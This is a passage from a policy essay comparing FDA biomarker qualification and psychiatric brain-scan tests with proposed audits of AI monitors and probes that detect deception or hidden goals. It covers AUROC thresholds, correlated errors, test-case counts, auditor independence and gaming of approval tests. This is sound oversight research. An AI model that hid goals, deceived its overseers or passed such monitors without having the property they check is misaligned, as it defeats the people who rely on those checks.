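Few biomarkers reach qualification. FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers at the start of the year and 63 projects in development, and Deo (2026), in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*, gives the same total of qualified biomarkers for the end of July. *Data-Driven Insights*, from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, examined the 61 projects accepted up to July 2025, by which time eight biomarkers had qualified. About 39% of the accepted projects used imaging, but seven of the eight biomarkers that qualified used molecular tests, which detect genes or proteins. Teams took a median of 31 months just to prepare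 a plan for validating their biomarker.

The low total probably exaggerates how hard it is to validate a biomarker. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) partly blames incentives, because one company or consortium pays for evidence that its competitors can use. A company that seeks acceptance of a biomarker only for its own drug can keep its data private and may finish sooner. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* describes a market failure of sorts, in which nobody is in charge of developing biomarkers. AI companies might be just as reluctant to pay for test cases that their competitors could use.

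The closest precedent for an AI monitor is AIM-NASH, which in December 2025 became the first AI drug development tool qualified by the FDA. It scores liver biopsies for fat, inflammation and scarring in trials for a fatty liver disease. In the validation studies, pathologists' scores with its help were about as close to an expert consensus as those of individual pathologists working without it. A pathologist must look at the whole slide before accepting or rejecting each score. A monitor for cyberattack requests could work the same way because a reviewer can read the request, but a reviewer checking a deception monitor has no comparable evidence to examine.

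### Standards for reporting and judging studies

Medicine also has checklists for the studies themselves. STARD covers studies of a test's accuracy, and its current version, *STARD 2015*, has 30 items. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* lists what changed from the 2003 version. Researchers should now state the test's intended use, how they chose the sample size, and whether they set the cut-off before seeing the results. They should also include a diagram of what happened to every participant. This makes it easy to spot exclusions, such as the 11 of 36 volunteers whom Kozel and colleagues left out of their mock-crime results because the ring-and-watch test had failed on them.

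Reviewers use PROBAST to judge prediction models that others have built. They answer questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, then rate the risk that the reported accuracy is wrong. Chen and colleagues used it and rated 83.1% of psychiatric imaging models as having a high risk of bias. PROBAST and STARD now both have versions for AI. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items, such as those on dataset handling.

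These checklists can't make a test accurate. A study could follow STARD perfectly and still report a useless test, but readers could tell that it was useless.

Research on the internals of AI models has no agreed equivalent. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. The paper suggests basic checks, such as repeating the analysis on a random network, reporting negative cases and following up a probe with an intervention. It also warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

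For monitors in particular, Gao proposes a "contract" with eight fields that a developer fills in before making any claim:

- what the monitor predicts;
- what information a competitor without activations could see;
- which cases are too closely related to appear in both training and test data;
- when the monitor reads the activations, relative to the action;
- the unit that an alarm applies to, such as a request or a whole task;
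- the competing method;
- how the developer set the threshold;
- the costs of running the monitor and handling its alarms.

If the evidence for a field is missing, the developer has to make a weaker claim.

### Brain scans for sale

A checklist for researchers doesn't stop anyone from selling a test. Some private clinics offer psychiatric patients a SPECT scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow in the brain, and suggest that it can diagnose them objectively and reliably. *Neuroimaging in psychiatry* (2019) argues that this use lacks empirical support, exposes patients to radioactivity and can draw them away from treatments that work.

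The clinics can do this because the FDA mainly regulates products, not how doctors use them. A doctor can generally use a scanner and a tracer that are legal for examining other brain conditions to look for depression. There is plenty of demand, since patients, parents and clinicians say they are receptive to brain scans for diagnosis, perhaps because psychiatrists so often disagree.

Patients also have little chance of noticing a wrong result. Someone who gets a scan, a diagnosis and a prescription, and then feels better, may well credit the scan, even though a psychiatrist might have prescribed the same drug without it or the patient might have recovered anyway. Readers of an AI company's safety report would have a similar problem with a reassuring probe result, because a model that passed and then behaved well might have behaved well regardless.

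### A pilot with six rules

Seth and Sankarapu have written the most specific proposal for using probes in regulation. They want AI companies and outside auditors to try it voluntarily first. Each of its six rules addresses at least one problem that affected brain tests.

A regulator should require a testable claim. The company must claim that its model reliably does something in a stated context, and the auditor must be able to decide whether it did on test cases that the auditor controls. This rule would prevent the kind of drift that ruined the hormone test for depression. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, but an auditor can check that by reading the model's answers, without looking inside the model. The claims that led them to look inside models, such as the absence of a hidden goal, don't fit the rule unless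 someone finds a reference standard for them.

In addition to ordinary statistics on how often the model refuses, the company supplies three lines of evidence: a probe that detects the relevant prompts, an experiment showing that the model refuses less often when certain components are switched off, and a comparison showing that the probe's signal first appeared during safety training. The experiment improves on most brain studies because it can reveal when a probe is detecting something the model doesn't use.

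**Preset thresholds.** The auditor or another independent body sets minimum results in advance, so that a company can't lower them after seeing its results. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, switching off the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference between before and after training must be greater than zero. The last minimum is very weak, because even if training had no effect on the signal, random variation would produce a difference above zero about half the time.

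An auditor could repeat the company's analysis inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps the company's model and training data secret. The auditor would use the company's published code and record any deviation from it. This would catch invented results and undisclosed choices, which matter a great deal when 70 teams can analyse the same brain scans in 70 ways. It isn't external validation, because the auditor would also reproduce any mistake in the company's code or confound in its data. Seth and Sankarapu think the method is feasible now for probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but not yet for the full set of evidence on the largest models.

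A regulator could require the company and the auditor to agree beforehand on a compute limit, such as one day on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. This is meant to stop the company from using more and more compute until it gets a good result, and the auditor from searching until something looks bad. The limit would constrain experiments on large models much more than it would constrain probes. Once the activations are stored, fitting a linear probe might take ten seconds, which would allow more than 8,000 fits in a day. The limit also doesn't cover what the company tried before the audit.

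**Publication of failures.** The auditor publishes a report even if it reproduces the results only partly or not at all. No such rule applied to Semrau's lie-detection scans. Even with this rule, a company that expects to fail can stay out of a voluntary pilot.

### Three monitors with the same AUROC

The AUROC minimum looks demanding, but it doesn't fix a false-alarm rate or guarantee that a monitor detects anything at the rate an operator chooses. All three of these monitors have an AUROC of 0.95:

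| How the scores fall | Cases detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 95% of cases score above every non-case, and the rest below every non-case | 95% |
| Cases and non-cases form bell curves of the same width | 50% |
| 5% of non-cases score above every case, and the rest below every case | 0% |

The 50% comes from a short calculation. If the averages of two such bell curves are d standard deviations apart, then

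AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the calculation for depression scans. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a d of 2.33. The threshold that only 1% of non-cases exceed is also 2.33 standard deviations above their average, exactly where the cases have theirs, so half of the cases fall below it.

Seth and Sankarapu based their minimum on the early deception study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. When Cooney and colleagues corrected that study's alarm threshold, the probe's sensitivity fell, but its AUROC would have stayed the same because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A better minimum would state a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate together, such as catching 80% of cases while flagging no more than 0.1% of honest tasks.

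### Three lines of evidence, one mistake

Requiring three kinds of evidence helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each kind wrongly supports 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, all three will support only 0.1% of false claims. But if half of each kind's errors come from a shared flaw, all three will support about 5%, fifty times as many.

A poor set of prompts could distort all the evidence in the same way. If every dangerous prompt in the set used technical vocabulary and no harmless one did, the probe could learn to detect the vocabulary. The components that matter for refusal could be those that respond to that vocabulary, and safety training could have created that response. All the evidence would be consistent, but the model might still help someone who made a dangerous request in plain words.

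Seth and Sankarapu reply that no single line of evidence should be decisive, and that agreement between three is still better than relying on one. They also want the pilot to include deliberately difficult tests and report uncertainty, so that nobody confuses reproducing a probe's result with verifying the model's safety. If the evidence isn't reproducible, they would rather governments ask for more modest safety claims than accept a weak substitute.

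They answer the complaint that the methods are too immature by saying that this is why the pilot is voluntary. That is a reasonable defence of an experiment. But they also hope that by 2028 a company could give EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit, stating the probe's AUROC and how large an effect switching off components had. An official who receives the certificate may not remember that the method began as an experiment.

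### Seven requirements

The pilot's rules, together with the reasons that brain tests failed, suggest what a regulator should ask for:

| Requirement | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated context of use | Tests drifting into new uses | Giving up broader claims | The company proposes it and the regulator approves it |
| Independent test cases | High accuracy only on familiar data | Finding and confirming cases | A public institute or a group of companies |
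| Locked threshold | Cut-offs chosen to suit the results | Almost none | The company, which gives the auditor a copy |
| Error rates per decision | Small error rates that add up | More independent cases | The auditor |
| Comparison with a text-based monitor | Internal access that adds nothing | Computing time | The auditor |
| Revalidation after updates | Results that no longer apply | Repeated testing | The company, with spot checks |
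| Disclosure of all runs | Reporting only the best result | Loss of confidentiality | The company keeps a log and the auditor reads it |

A context of use for a monitor could be as short as the one for bone density. It might say that the monitor selects transcripts for human review when a particular version of a model writes code, and that the absence of an alarm is not evidence of honesty. The company would then have to apply separately before using the monitor to clear a new model for release.

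Independent test cases are probably the hardest requirement to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of cases, an auditor needs 29 confirmed cases if the monitor catches all of them, and 46 if it misses one. At five minutes per transcript, one person could check the almost 3,000 honest cases needed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in about six weeks, but 46 confirmed cases of natural deception by one model may not exist. The test cases should stay private because, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, a test that decides approval creates pressure to pass it without having the property it is meant to detect.

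The number of cases needed also depends on what the regulator is deciding. Each case is a transcript if the question is whether a transcript needs review, but a whole model if the question is whether a model has a hidden goal. The auditor then needs 29 models with hidden goals, all of them detected. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned from one original, and Cooney and colleagues built 13 from two closely related models. Asking the same model more questions doesn't add cases. Only the company, or someone it gives access to, can make model organisms from its unreleased model.

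A regulator should require locking everything that affects an alarm, including the threshold, the probe's weights and the rule for combining scores from different tokens. US courts already consider a technique's known error rate under *Daubert*, but a monitor's error rate stays valid only if nobody changes these parts after it is measured.

The text-based monitor should have access to everything the company could realistically provide, including the model's written reasoning. It should be tested on the same cases, and with the same limit on false alarms, as the monitor that reads the model's internals. If it does as well, the regulator can use it and avoid the harder problem of getting legal access to those internals. If the two monitors make different mistakes, the regulator may want both.

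Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Duan found that fine-tuning harmed monitors far more often than quantisation did, so a regulator could require a full test after any further training and a quick check after quantisation. A deception monitor might also need new labels after an update.

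Companies may resist disclosing all runs more than any other requirement, since a log of failed probes could help competitors. The auditor could read the full log and publish only the number of attempts and the range of results. Medicine hasn't solved the problem of sharing failed results either. Friends of Cancer Research complains that the FDA's programme doesn't systematically keep the lessons from failed or withdrawn biomarkers, so later teams may repeat the same work.

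All of this depends on auditors being free to report bad news. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving between audit jobs and AI companies, and to work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

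### Relying too early or waiting too long

A regulator that insisted on all seven requirements before looking at any probe could wait for years. During the wait for the bone-density measure, osteoporosis trials had to count fractures, which can take two to five years and requires many more patients. Such delays matter more for AI, because a company might replace its best model several times in the 31 months that a typical team needs to plan the validation of a biomarker.

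How much harm an imperfect monitor can do depends on whether it replaces other checks or adds to them. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal and existing checks find half of them. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in those checks, the expected number of hidden goals that nobody finds is:

| | Monitor detects 60% | Monitor detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing checks only | 5 | 5 |
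| Monitor instead of existing checks | 4 | 7 |
| Monitor and existing checks | 2 | 3.5 |

Replacing the other checks with the monitor is risky because nobody knows how sensitive it is to hidden goals. Adding the monitor to those checks helps in both columns, so waiting to use it until someone has measured its sensitivity would leave more hidden goals undetected. But with a false-positive rate of 10%, nine honest models would face an investigation. People may also relax the other checks once a model has passed the monitor, as officials seem to have done with employees who passed a polygraph.

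This favours using a monitor's alarms to start investigations long before accepting an absence of alarms as a reason to end them. Friends of Cancer Research recommends a similar tiered system for biomarkers, in which the FDA recognises a biomarker for more uses as the evidence improves and requires stronger proof where the risks are higher. An AI regulator could require a stated context of use, a locked threshold and a log of all runs from the start, since these are easy to provide, and accept alarms as a reason to look more closely. Before treating an absence of alarms as a reason to approve a model, it should also require enough independent cases to show how often the monitor misses problems.

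A refusal can also speed up approval if it comes with clear instructions. The FDA's advisers voted against the amyloid scan but told Avid what evidence was missing, and the FDA approved the scan the following year.
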